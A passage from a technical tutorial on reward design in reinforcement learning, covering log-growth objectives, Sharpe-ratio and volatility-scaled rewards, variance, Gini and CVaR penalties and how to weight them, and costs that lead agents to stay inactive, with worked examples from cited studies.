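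Maximising the average reward per step, a common alternative to discounting, does not help with the gamble either. It still averages over runs first, so staking everything remains optimal. The 2026 tutorial by Baumann and colleagues reviews two other remedies. One adds to the objective an estimate of the growth rate along a single run. The other leaves the rewards unchanged but trains the agent on many consecutive rounds per episode. In long episodes, runs with huge gains are so rare that the training data hardly ever contain one, and the average return in the data is close to the typical outcome. The agent therefore learns safer stakes because it underestimates the expected return. Researchers have so far tried these methods only in fairly simple environments.

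### Is log growth the right goal?

Many economists reject the idea that log growth is the one correct objective. They usually describe attitudes to risk with a *utility function*, which assigns a subjective value to each level of wealth, and assume that people maximise its expected value. The logarithm is only one such function. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, considers an investor who divides wealth between a safe asset that grows at rate r and a risky one with average growth rate μ and volatility σ. For a standard family of utility functions, the best share to put in the risky asset is

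$$\theta = \frac{\mu - r}{a\,\sigma^2}$$

where a measures aversion to risk and the logarithm is the case a = 1. If μ is 8%, r is 2% and σ is 20%, the log investor puts 150% of their wealth into the risky asset, borrowing the extra half, while an investor with a = 3 puts in 50%. In the coin gamble, a = 2 gives a stake of about 12.5% instead of 25%. On this view, a designer who chooses log rewards has chosen a level of risk aversion on the owner's behalf.

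Peters and Adamou (2018) argue in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* that the right utility function depends on how wealth evolves rather than on personality. Maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth makes it grow fastest over time when gains multiply wealth, while maximizing expected money does so when gains add fixed amounts. Ford replied, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, that any finite series of gambles is equivalent to a single one. For example, two rounds of the coin gamble at full stake amount to one bet with a 25% chance of losing 64%, a 50% chance of losing 10% and a 25% chance of gaining 125%. If the owner cares only about the final amount, repetition alone is no reason to change their attitude to risk.

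Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, found experimentally that people's choices fitted a roughly logarithmic utility function when gains were multiplicative and a roughly linear one when they were additive. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"*, cite laboratory results as evidence that their theory makes predictions of its own. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, had already criticised an early version of the experiment. Participants made 312 choices per condition, but only 10, picked at random, counted towards the payment. The odds of the final payment were also harder to work out in the multiplicative condition, which could by itself make people more cautious. Even if the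 result holds, it cannot settle what an owner should want from an agent, because it only describes how people choose.

Doctor and colleagues also give an example in which hardly anyone would choose the process with the higher log growth. Someone with $10,000 faces three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every time, which leaves a thousandth of a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 with probability 0.9999 and otherwise divides it by 10²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. B leaves $10 million with a probability of 99.97%, but its log growth is far lower than A's because the logarithm heavily weights the small chance of disaster. Over tens of thousands of rounds, B would almost certainly ruin anyone who chose it, so the example mainly counts against using log growth for short sequences.

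Log-optimal betting can lead to heavy losses, even over a long series of bets. The economist Paul Samuelson, a long-standing critic of this strategy, known as the Kelly criterion, raised this as one of his objections. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, agrees and gives an example with 1,000 simulated investors who each start with 1,000 and make 700 favourable bets. With log-optimal stakes, the median investor finished with 17,269 and the unluckiest with 18. With half those stakes, the median was 8,043 and the minimum 145, and the share of investors who finished ahead rose from 87% to 95%. Ziemba still recommends log-optimal betting for many uses, often with reduced stakes. He cites a result by Harry Markowitz that, with probability 1, the investor with the higher log growth eventually stays ahead forever, though the result doesn't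 specify how long that takes.

The best unit depends partly on what the owner does with the money. Suppose 100 agents play the coin gamble, each with its own coin, and the owner pools their wealth and divides it equally again after every round. If they all stake everything, the pool's typical log growth is about 0.048 a round, compared with −0.053 for an agent playing alone. The money reward therefore works well for the pool, even though it ruins a single agent. If the owner instead needs regular withdrawals, final wealth is not enough to judge a policy under either reward. Toda similarly objects that maximising growth gives no guidance on how much to spend and when.

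### The Sharpe ratio as a reward

Investors often judge a strategy by its *Sharpe ratio*, the average gain above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of the gains. The first of two problems with using it as a reward is that it describes a whole series and does not split into a sum of separate rewards for each step, because the effect of each gain depends on the gains before it. Suppose a strategy has gained 1% and then 2%, and the safe asset earns nothing. The ratio is 1.5/0.5 = 3. A further gain of 6% lowers it to 1.39, because the gains now vary more. After gains of −2% and 4%, the same 6% would raise the ratio from 0.33 to 0.78.

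The second problem is that the ratio sometimes doesn't depend on the size of the stake. In the coin gamble, a stake of F has an average proportional gain of 0.05F and a standard deviation of 0.45F, so the ratio is 1/9 for every stake above zero. An agent heading for ruin therefore gets the same ratio as one that stakes 25%.

Using log gains in the ratio makes it sensitive to the stake, but it then favours tiny stakes. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* considers an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning. A 20% stake maximises log growth, but dividing log growth by its standard deviation makes it optimal not to bet, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the stake. The same happens in the coin gamble, where the ratio is about 0.11 for very small stakes and falls to 0.056 at 25%. An agent trained to maximise this ratio would therefore bet very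 little, even if its designer chose the ratio to encourage steady growth.

Moody and Saffell, in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, used a *differential Sharpe ratio* that provides a reward at every step. The idea is to keep a running average A of the gains and a running average B of their squares, and to reward each new gain x for how much it moves the ratio A/√(B − A²). If each average moves a small fraction η of the way towards its new value, the ratio changes by approximately η times

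$$D_t = \frac{B_{t-1}\,(x_t - A_{t-1}) - \tfrac{1}{2}A_{t-1}\,(x_t^2 - B_{t-1})}{\left(B_{t-1} - A_{t-1}^2\right)^{3/2}}$$

The first term in the numerator rewards gains above the average, and the second penalises large squared gains as long as the average is positive. Suppose gains have averaged 0.1% with a standard deviation of 1%, so that in percentage units A is 0.1 and B is 1.01. A gain of 1% then earns a reward of 0.91 and a gain of 5% earns 3.75. The reward peaks at a gain of B/A = 10.1% and then falls, so a gain of 15% earns only 3.85.

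When the running average is negative, the second term changes sign and large swings in either direction add to the reward. With A = −0.1, a gain of 5% gives a reward of 6.35. An agent with a poor recent record therefore has an incentive to take more risk. The same gain can produce different rewards at different times, so the agent needs A and B as part of its state. Otherwise, the rewards will seem to change for no reason.

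### Dividing by recent volatility

A simpler method divides each gain by the standard deviation of recent price changes, known as *trailing volatility*. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, use a reward of this kind for agents that trade cryptocurrencies. Leaving out a further penalty for holding assets during market crashes, it is

$$\text{reward} = \frac{f\,p - k\,|f - f_{\text{prev}}|}{s + \delta}$$

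where f is the invested share of the account, f_prev the share one step earlier, p the next proportional price change, k the cost of trading and s the trailing volatility. The small constant δ prevents division by zero.

Dividing each day's return by that day's volatility can change which action is best, because positions and trading costs carry over from one day to the next. If today's action had no effect on later steps, the division would scale all of today's options by the same factor and leave the best one unchanged. Suppose an agent pays 0.2% to enter a position when volatility is 1%, and gains 0.5% the next day, when volatility is 5%. The account grows by 0.3%, but the rewards are −0.2 and +0.1. Without discounting, they total −0.1, so staying out is optimal even though the trade makes money.

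In the pilot by Aldridge and colleagues, one type of agent ended up holding nothing in two of the three currencies. Its reward also included penalties for volatility and turnover, and the researchers attribute the result to a strong volatility penalty. The pilot trained each configuration only once, so it cannot show how much dividing gain by risk contributed.

In *Risk-Averse Policies for Natural Gas Futures Trading Using Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Hêche, Barakat and colleagues tested whether such a reward makes agents cautious. The agents traded Dutch gas futures, which are contracts to buy or sell gas at a set price on a later date. They traded on daily data from 2017 to 2022, could hold up to 10 contracts in either direction and could change their position by at most 3 contracts a day. The reward was the position times the next price change, divided by the standard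 deviation of the ten latest changes. The researchers call this a Sharpe ratio, although it uses one day's change instead of an average. They measured profit over four 90-day test periods, without trading costs.

Early attempts to train a deep Q-network on plain profit gave poor results, and standardising the profits did not help much. The first promising results came with the Sharpe-based reward. The paper gives no figures for the earlier attempts, so the size of the improvement is unknown. With the Sharpe-based reward, the seven agents that maximised expected return made average profits of 563 to 882, compared with 373 for a conventional model that predicted whether the price would rise or fall.

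However, most of the agents were not more cautious than the conventional model, which ignored volatility during training. The measure was how often a policy held at least 7 contracts while volatility was high, as a percentage of the count for a policy that always held the maximum. The conventional model scored 40%. Six of the seven agents scored higher, up to 61%, and the other scored 27%.

The formula helps explain this. Doubling the position doubles the reward at any level of volatility, so an agent that expects the price to rise still does best with the largest position it can hold. Hêche and colleagues suggest that the division mainly kept rewards at a similar size in calm and turbulent markets. That would explain why the agents learned better without becoming more careful.

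Changing what agents maximise can make their policies more cautious. Some agents estimate the whole distribution of possible returns, so they can choose actions by the average of the worst outcomes instead of the average of all outcomes. For one algorithm, using only the worst 30% of outcomes reduced the share of risky positions from 61% to 13% and average profit from 666 to 266. The effect was not reliable across algorithms, since the same change increased the share of risky positions for another.

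## Adding a volatility penalty and setting its weight

Dividing each gain by recent volatility did not make most of the gas-trading agents cautious. A designer can instead subtract a penalty that grows with variation, multiplied by a weight λ (lambda). The designer must then choose which kind of variation to penalise and how large to make λ.

### Variation between episodes and variation between steps

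The older approach penalises the variance of the return G, which measures how much the total differs from one episode to the next. It maximises the *mean-variance objective*:

$$\mathbb{E}[G] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(G)$$

Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, point out that many investors look at their results every day, not just at the end of the year. They therefore penalise the variance of single-step rewards, which they call *reward volatility*. Let J = (1 − γ)E[G], the average reward per step with later steps discounted. Reward volatility is

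$$\nu^2 = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,(r_{t+1}-J)^2\Big]$$

and the *mean-volatility objective* is J − λν².

A small task from the same paper shows how the two differ. It has no randomness, and the agent can repeat either of two actions forever. Rewards alternate between −1 and 1/γ for the first action, and between −10 and 10/γ for the second. Both actions have a return of 0 with no variance, but reward volatility is 1/γ for the first and 100/γ for the second. A mean-variance agent is therefore indifferent between them, and if the second action earns even slightly more, the agent always picks it. A mean-volatility agent may give up the extra return to avoid the repeated losses of 10.

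Reward volatility also has a limitation, because it does not capture how rewards add up over time. Suppose one policy receives +1 or −1 on a new coin toss at every step, and another tosses a coin once and then receives the same +1 or −1 forever. Reward volatility is 1 for both, but at γ = 0.9 the return variance is 5.3 for the first and 100 for the second.

The second policy has the largest return variance that its reward volatility allows. Bisi and colleagues prove that

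$$\mathrm{Var}(G) \le \frac{\nu^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The difference between a return and its mean is the discounted sum of the terms r − J. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of that sum is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the discounted sum of the squared terms. The expected value of the latter sum is ν²/(1 − γ), so the variance of the return is at most ν²/(1 − γ)². Low reward volatility therefore guarantees low return variance, but not the other way round. The bound can be loose, as the repeated coin tosses show.

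A weight tuned for one objective does not carry over to the other. With independent rewards and γ = 0.9, the expected return is 10 times J but the return variance is only 5.3 times ν², so under the mean-variance objective the same λ gives a penalty about half as strong relative to the expected return. With the single coin toss, the penalty is ten times as strong.

### Why the per-step penalty is easier to optimise

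A *Bellman equation* expresses the value of a state and action through the next reward and the value of whatever follows. Q-learning relies on one. Reward volatility has one too, because it is a sum with one term per step:

$$X(s,a) = (r - J)^2 + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[X(s',a')\big]$$

Here X is the discounted volatility the agent will collect from this step on. The variance of the return is harder to split up, because squaring a sum produces products of rewards from different steps.

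*An Alternative to Variance* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) notes that return variance has a recursive formula, but that an algorithm can't use it to build the best policy by working backwards from the end of the episode. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent either to state A, where the episode ends with no reward, or to state B, where it can accept or refuse a reward of 10. An agent already in B should accept, since a certain 10 has no variance. From the start of the episode, however, accepting gives an expected return of 5 and a variance of 25. At λ = 0.3, that scores 5 − 7.5 = −2.5, while refusing scores 0, so the optimal policy refuses the reward, because variance penalises unusually good outcomes as well as bad ones.

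In the per-step version, the agent effectively receives r − λ(r − J)², which changes during training because J depends on the policy. Bisi and colleagues show that the policy gradient is still correct if the algorithm treats J as fixed during each update, because the deviations r − J average out to zero and so a tiny change in J has no first-order effect on the volatility. This let them adapt trust region policy optimization, a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. In the idealised form of their version, no update lowers the mean-volatility objective.

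### The penalty weight has units

Suppose an agent invests a share w of its account, between 0 and 1, in an asset whose daily proportional gain has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The rest earns nothing, and trading is free. With a variance penalty, the agent maximises

$$\mu w - \lambda\sigma^2 w^2$$

The slope, μ − 2λσ²w, is zero at

$$w = \frac{\mu}{2\lambda\sigma^2}$$

| Unit of reward | μ | σ | λ | Best position |
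|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 2.5 | 100% |
| Percent | 0.05 | 1 | 2.5 | 1% |
| Percent | 0.05 | 1 | 0.025 | 100% |
| Either | 0 | Any | Any positive | 0 |

The first two rows describe the same asset and differ only in whether the designer writes 0.0005 or 0.05%, yet the best position falls from the whole account to a hundredth of it. Multiplying rewards by k multiplies the expected gain by k but the variance by k², so the penalty becomes k times as strong relative to the gain. λ has a unit, such as "per percent" or "per dollar", that depends on the unit of reward. To keep the same optimal policy, the designer has to divide λ by k.

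An agent trained on the second row could learn perfectly and still look broken, because it would invest only 1% of the account and earn almost nothing. Full investment would score 0.05 − 2.5 = −2.45 a day. In the last row, staying out of the market is correct at any positive weight, because an agent should not hold an asset that has no average gain and that it cannot predict.

When rewards are fractions of current wealth, the position formula matches the previous section's formula from utility theory, with risk aversion a = 2λ. A weight of 2.5 corresponds to a risk aversion of 5, and log rewards correspond roughly to a weight of 0.5. The designer can therefore choose λ by asking how cautious the owner is. The step length matters less than the unit of reward. If daily gains are independent, switching to weekly rewards multiplies both μ and σ² by about 5, which leaves the best position unchanged.

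### Why agents struggle under a variance penalty

Even with a suitable weight, the agent has to estimate the effect of its actions on the variance. For a policy with parameters θ, the gradient is

$$\nabla \mathrm{Var}(G) = \mathbb{E}\Big[G^2\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[G]\,\nabla\mathbb{E}[G]$$

The squared return makes this estimate sensitive to the size of the rewards. Returns of 9 and 11 have a variance of 1, and so do returns of 39 and 41, but the squares are 81 and 121 in the first case and 1,521 and 1,681 in the second. The algorithm has to find a small difference between two large, noisy numbers, and adding a constant to every return makes those numbers larger without changing the risk.

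The last term also requires independent samples. If an algorithm estimates (E[G])² by squaring the return of one episode, the estimate averages E[G²]. This is too high by exactly the variance, so the estimated variance is always zero. The product E[G]∇E[G] has the same problem, which algorithms usually avoid by estimating the two factors from separate sets of episodes. An unbiased estimate of reward volatility needs three sets. Bisi and colleagues use one set anyway, because the resulting bias shrinks as the number of episodes grows.

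An agent also tends to have clear evidence that holding an asset adds volatility, and so incurs the penalty, long before it has clear evidence of the gain. In the one-asset example, the error in an estimate of μ after n days is about σ/√n, so it takes 1,600 days of data to reduce the error to half of μ. If gains follow a bell curve, an estimate of the variance is accurate to about 10% after 200 days.

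A penalty can even create a local optimum at failure. Suppose a game returns D for success and 0 for failure, and the agent succeeds with probability p. The mean-variance objective is

$$pD - \lambda\,p(1-p)\,D^2$$

With λ = 0.04 and D = 20, the score rises with the success rate p throughout. With D = 40, it falls until p reaches about 19%. An agent that starts below that rate therefore learns to succeed less often, because occasional successes make the returns vary more and the penalty for that outweighs the gain. It does so even though succeeding every time has no variance and gives the highest possible score.

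### Doubling the goal reward

Luo, Liu and colleagues tested this sensitivity to scale in a maze. Each step gave a reward of −1, except on one square, where the reward was randomly −15, −1 or 13, which also averaged −1. A short path to the goal crossed that square, and a slightly longer path avoided it. A cautious agent should take the longer path regardless of the size of the goal reward, because that reward is certain.

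With a goal reward of 20, the basic mean-variance method performed well when it used separate sets of episodes, and a method that penalised per-step variance also found the safe path. When the goal reward rose to 40, all three methods that penalised return variance did worse, and the per-step method failed.

These failures may have different causes. With the return variance penalty, the safe path is just as safe as before and earns 20 more, so the higher reward made a good policy harder to learn. With the per-step variance penalty, the goal reward itself counts as volatility. Luo and colleagues calculate that the per-step variance of the safe path is 10 with a goal reward of 10 and about 36.4 with a goal reward of 20. These figures fit a path of ten steps with a reward of −1 each, followed by a step to the goal.

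With a volatility penalty, raising the goal reward can make an agent avoid the goal. An agent that never reaches the goal has an average reward of −1 and no volatility, so it scores −1. On the safe path with a goal reward of 20, the average reward is 0.91 and the penalty at λ = 0.1 is 3.64, so the agent scores −2.73, which is worse than staying away. The highest weight at which the goal is still worth reaching falls from 0.1 to 0.052 to 0.027 as the goal reward rises from 10 to 20 to 40.

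The effect is worse early in training. One per-step method replaces each reward r with r − λr² + 2λry, where y is the current average reward. At λ = 0.1 and y = −1, a goal reward of 20 becomes −24, while the reward for an ordinary step becomes −0.9. With γ = 0.9, wandering forever gives a discounted return of −9, which is better than the return from reaching the goal, so the agent does best to avoid it.

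The researchers saw similar failures in LunarLander, a simple simulation in which an agent lands a spacecraft. A successful landing earned a reward of 100, and landing on the right half of the ground added a large random reward with a mean of zero. None of the four variance-based methods learned to land reliably. One learned to land midway through training and then lost the ability.

### Measures that grow in proportion to the rewards

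The alternative that Luo and colleagues proposed is *Gini deviation*, half the average absolute difference between two independent returns G and G′:

$$\mathrm{GD}(G) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|G - G'|$$

Replacing the absolute difference with its square would give the variance. Another option is *CVaR deviation*, which is the ordinary average minus the conditional value at risk (CVaR). CVaR is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. The table shows these measures for a bet with a 90% chance of winning $10 and a 10% chance of losing $10.

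| Measure | In dollars | In cents | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 8 | 800 | 100 times |
| Variance | 36 | 360,000 | 10,000 times |
| Gini deviation | 1.8 | 180 | 100 times |
| CVaR deviation (worst 10%) | 18 | 1,800 | 100 times |

With Gini or CVaR deviation, switching from dollars to cents doesn't require a new weight. Both also avoid the trap in the success-or-failure game, because the objective rises with p from the start at any weight below 1, however large D is.

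However, these measures don't set the size of a position smoothly. In the one-asset example, doubling w doubles both the expected gain and the Gini deviation, so the best choice is to invest everything or nothing. If daily gains follow a bell curve, the agent should invest fully when λ is below about 0.089 and stay out when it is above. For weekly gains the threshold rises to about 0.2, because the mean grows fivefold while the deviation grows only by a factor of √5. A designer who wants the penalty to produce a partial position, such as 30%, is better off with variance.

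The Gini method learned cautious policies in the maze and in LunarLander, where the variance-based methods struggled. It also did better than the other return-based methods in three simulated robot tasks with noisy regions, although the per-step method learned to avoid those regions too. It needs many episodes for each update, so it uses data less efficiently than methods that update after every step.

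Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to nine measures in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*. Besides variance, Gini deviation and CVaR deviation, they tested the standard deviation, the average distance from the mean, the average distance from the median, the range between a high and a low quantile, and versions of variance and standard deviation that count only below-average returns. The tasks were LunarLander, two simulated robots and a maze with four kinds of noise, and each setting had ten training runs.

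Variance and its below-average version had by far the noisiest gradients and often failed to produce a reasonable policy. With each of the other seven measures, the agent found the safe path in the maze. In LunarLander, it landed on the quiet side more than 80% of the time with CVaR deviation, Gini deviation, average distance from the mean or below-average standard deviation, but less than 60% of the time with ordinary standard deviation or distance from the median. The quantile range ignores everything outside its limits, so it was slow to detect rare extreme rewards. It was also extremely sensitive to the weight. CVaR deviation and below-average standard deviation worked across the widest range of weights.

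The two studies share three authors, so the case for Gini deviation comes largely from the people who proposed it for this purpose, though their second study ranks CVaR deviation at least as high. The researchers also designed the tasks so that caution would be easy to recognise, and they left out some robot tasks where even agents without a penalty failed once the noise was added. We don't yet know whether the ranking holds in markets or factories.

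### Blindness to success

Some designers drop the average and maximise only CVaR. The standard algorithm runs a batch of episodes and learns from the worst few. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this algorithm can ignore every good strategy the agent tries, a problem they call *blindness to success*.

In the maze, reaching the goal earns a reward of 16, and each step subtracts 1, up to a total of 32. In 20% of episodes, a guard on the short path imposes a penalty averaging 32. The short path has the highest expected return, while the long path has the highest CVaR at the 5% level. During training with the standard algorithm, the agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes. None of those episodes was among the worst 5%, so the algorithm never learned from them. In most updates, the agent had wandered until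 the limit in all of the worst episodes, for a return of exactly −32. Because these returns were identical, the gradient was zero.

Greenberg and colleagues also calculate how unlikely the agent is to escape. Suppose a share β of episodes has the same lowest return and the algorithm learns from a smaller share α. With N episodes per update, the probability of any progress within n updates is at most

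$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$$

For β = 25%, α = 5% and N = 400, the probability is below one in ten million even after a million updates. Larger batches lower this bound further, because the worst few episodes are then more likely to be identical.

The remedy has two parts. The algorithm starts by learning from all episodes and gradually narrows its focus to the worst ones, reaching the final level after 80% of training. It also runs more episodes under dangerous conditions, such as with an expensive guard. Gradual narrowing alone led the agent to the short path, because early training optimises the average, which favours that path. Running more dangerous episodes alone left the algorithm unable to learn from successful ones. Only the combination taught the agent to take the long path. In a driving simulation, the combination cut the CVaR cost by 28%, while standard CVaR training produced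 a worse CVaR than training on the average. The method requires some control over the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator but impossible with historical market data.

CVaR deviation is less exposed to this problem. Expected return minus λ times CVaR deviation equals

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[G] + \lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}(G)$$

When λ is below 1, the agent still learns from all its episodes through the first term. At λ = 1, only CVaR is left, and above 1 the agent gains from lowering its average.

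Later work has sought remedies that don't need control over the environment. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) combines a risk-neutral policy with a risk-averse one. *Return Capping* (2025) keeps every episode but counts any return above a cap as equal to the cap, so a success still scores better than a failure. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) uses the gradients of return quantiles to speed up learning, and still lists blindness to success as one reason CVaR training is slow.

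### Finding a weight by trial

Panda, Li and colleagues (2026) return to variance in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* and estimate it more simply. Earlier actor–critic methods trained a second critic to predict the variance of returns. The new method uses the spread of the value estimates, measured either over the course of training or across ten parallel copies.

To set the weight, the researchers try several values and keep the one that reduces variability most without lowering the mean return by more than 5%. In a grid world where a central area had random rewards, a weight of 0.1 cut the variance of returns from about 3,000 to 500 with little change in the mean. The researchers then simulated a production line for superconducting wire, using a model fitted to 58,240 factory measurements and adding their own noise. Buyers want the wire's critical current, the largest current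 it can carry without loss, to be both high and steady.

| Weight | Mean return | Standard deviation of return | Mean critical current (A) | Standard deviation of critical current (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.84 | 6.78 | 339.7 | 55.4 |
| 0.001 | 57.95 | 5.11 | 332.7 | 28.2 |
| 0.01 | 56.59 | 2.52 | 318.3 | 14.1 |
| 0.1 | 57.03 | 2.52 | 322.6 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 58.04 | 4.16 | 329.3 | 21.3 |

The researchers selected a penalty weight of 0.01, though 0.1 gave a steadier current with a higher mean. At 0.01, the mean return fell by 3.8%, within the 5% limit, but the mean critical current fell by 6.3%. Limiting the loss of return therefore doesn't ensure an equally small loss of critical current, which is the quantity that people care about. At a weight of 1, the agent settled on nearly constant actions and variability rose again.

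A penalty weight is meaningful only within the method that uses it. With parallel copies, a weight of 0.01 raised the standard deviation of returns from 4.48 to 5.55, and the best result needed a weight of 0.1. The spread of value estimates is also a different quantity from the variance of returns. Panda and colleagues prove that training converges, but their proof holds for any bounded penalty, even one unrelated to risk, so the evidence that the method reduces risk comes from the experiments.

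### Choosing the measure and its weight

1. Decide when variation hurts. If people judge the agent by its final total, penalise variation in returns. If they can't tolerate a bad day, penalise variation in single-step rewards, but check that a large, certain reward for success doesn't count as volatility.
2. Choose the measure. Variance suits problems where the penalty should set the size of a position. CVaR deviation and below-average standard deviation suit problems where only bad outcomes matter. Gini deviation and CVaR deviation are safer choices if the reward scale may change.
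3. Train an agent without a penalty and record its mean return M and its variability V. The ratio M/V gives a natural scale for the weight. In the one-asset example it is 0.0005/0.0001 = 5. The position starts to shrink once λ passes half of that, and falls to 25% at twice that.
4. Try weights from about a tenth of M/V to a few times M/V. Introduce the penalty after the agent has begun to succeed, then hold the weight constant for the last part of training. A late penalty can leave the agent on a risky path that it has already learned, so compare several starting times.
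5. Select the weight by the evaluation measure, with a limit on how much of it the penalty may cost.
6. If the rewards are later multiplied by k, divide a variance weight by k. Leave the weight alone for measures that grow in proportion to the rewards.

The penalty's weight is probably too low if the agent behaves as it did without a penalty and its returns vary just as much. In the one-asset example, the position would stay at its upper limit.

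Signs that the weight is too high include actions that are nearly constant or close to zero, a mean return near that of doing nothing, or variability that stops falling while the mean keeps dropping. These signs are easier to interpret when the gain and the penalty are plotted separately, since their sum can be near zero for many reasons. If the agent is inactive, the designer can also score the policy from step 3 on the penalised objective. If that policy scores higher than the inactive one, the agent is stuck and a gentler start may help. If it scores lower, the designer can score it again with smaller positions before concluding that the weight is too high, because that version may still beat doing nothing.

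## Costs and penalties that teach an agent to do nothing

Designers often penalise things other than volatility, such as the energy a robot uses, the trades a trading agent makes, or the mistakes a language model makes. An agent can usually avoid these penalties by doing nothing, and many agents learn to do so. Sometimes doing nothing has the highest expected return under the reward as written, so better training would not help. In other cases a better policy exists, but the agent's clumsy early attempts bring more penalties than reward, and it stops trying before it learns to succeed.

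### A goal that is not worth the effort

Suppose an agent can stand still for a reward of 0 or walk to a goal 100 steps away. Each step of walking costs 0.1, and the agent receives 15 one step after it arrives. Without discounting, walking to the goal returns 15 − 10 = 5. With γ = 0.99, it returns

$$15 \times 0.99^{100} - 0.1 \times \frac{1-0.99^{100}}{1-0.99} = 5.49 - 6.34 = -0.85$$

Discounting reduces the goal reward to 37% of its original value but the total cost only to 63%, because the costs come earlier. Standing still is therefore optimal, and an agent that never moves has learned the right behavior. To make walking worthwhile, the designer has to raise the goal reward above 17.3 or the discount factor above about 0.9925.

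Another option is to subtract 0.1 from the reward at every step, whether or not the agent moves. With episodes of up to 300 steps and γ = 0.99, standing still then returns −9.5, while walking to the goal still returns −0.85. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) includes experiments with this kind of penalty in MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. With a reward of −1 per step, the agent had something to learn from at every step, and finding the goal was no longer the bottleneck, even in a deeper valley. A per-step penalty only works if the agent can't escape it by ending the episode early, as it could by falling into the pit in the maze.

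### Giving up before learning to succeed

Without discounting, a skilled agent earns 5 by walking to the goal, but an untrained agent often fails to reach it. Suppose every attempt takes 100 steps and succeeds with probability p. The agent's expected return is 15p − 10, which is positive only if p is above 2/3. Below that, training makes the agent less likely to try. If failed attempts take 300 steps instead of 100, the threshold rises to 6/7, or about 86%.

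The agent may still improve quickly enough to avoid giving up. Let q be the probability that it tries at all, so that its expected return is

$$J = q\,(15p - 10)$$

The slope in q is 15p − 10, and the slope in p is 15q, so the agent gains skill more slowly as it tries less often. If gradient ascent adjusts q and p directly in small steps, q² − (p − 2/3)² stays constant because its two terms change by the same amount. An agent that starts with p below 2/3 therefore learns to reach the goal only if q + p is initially above 2/3. For example, an agent that starts out trying half the time (q = 0.5) needs an initial success rate (p) above 17%.

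Real agents usually take longer to learn a skill than to stop trying. If p changes 100 times more slowly than q, the condition becomes q/10 + p > 2/3, and the same agent needs an initial success rate above 62%.

### Simulated pedestrians that stand still

Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds*, found both problems in a reward for simulated pedestrians. People tend to walk in ways that save energy, so energy use seems a natural basis for the reward. At a speed of v metres per second, a typical person uses about

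$$E = 2.23 + 1.26\,v^2$$

joules per second for each kilogram of body mass. The energy per metre is 2.23/v + 1.26v, which is lowest at v = √(2.23/1.26) = 1.33 metres per second, a comfortable walking speed.

In a simplified model in the paper, the reward is minus the energy used, the goal is 8 metres away, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps of a twelfth of a second each. These settings give the following totals.

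| Behaviour | Energy used (J/kg) | Discounted energy, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal at 1.33 m/s | 26.8 | 19.2 |
| Walk to the goal at 0.8 m/s | 30.4 | 17.7 |
| Stand still until the time limit | 37.2 | 16.1 |
| Walk at 1.33 m/s and miss the goal | 74.3 | 32.2 |

Without discounting, walking at the ideal speed uses the least energy. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, standing still is the global optimum, because much of its cost comes late in the episode, when discounting reduces it.

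Even without discounting, standing still is a local optimum. An untrained pedestrian that walks in the wrong direction uses twice as much energy as one that stands still. It hasn't yet learned to reach the goal, but it can reduce its energy use by slowing down. Standing still is the best policy overall if the time limit is less than twice the time needed for the walk, because walking at the ideal speed uses energy twice as fast as standing still.

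A penalty for collisions can have the same effect. In a scenario where 50 pedestrians crossed paths, a collision penalty of 20 left most of them stationary. This setting had the lowest energy use of all those tested, so it scored best on that measure even though it produced the worst crowd behavior.

In a later paper, Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*, solved the problem by also rewarding progress towards the goal. They set this reward at 2√(2.23 × 1.26) = 3.35 per metre, which is exactly the energy a metre costs at the ideal speed. For an agent heading straight for the goal, the reward per second becomes

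$$-2.23 - 1.26\,v^2 + 3.35\,v = -1.26\,(v - 1.33)^2$$

This reward is 0 at the ideal speed of 1.33 metres per second and negative at any other speed, including −2.23 for standing still. No policy can have a return above 0, so walking straight to the goal at the ideal speed is optimal whatever the discount factor.

The progress reward resembles potential-based shaping, but without the discount factor in γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Including that factor would have preserved the ranking of policies, so standing still would have remained optimal. The designers wanted to change the ranking because they cared about total energy, not discounted energy.

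Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested the new reward in five scenarios, with eight training runs each. They evaluated the agents by energy use plus a penalty for not reaching the goal. Without the progress reward, the average was between 450 and 464 in every scenario, because the agents stood still. With it, the average was between 67 and 109.

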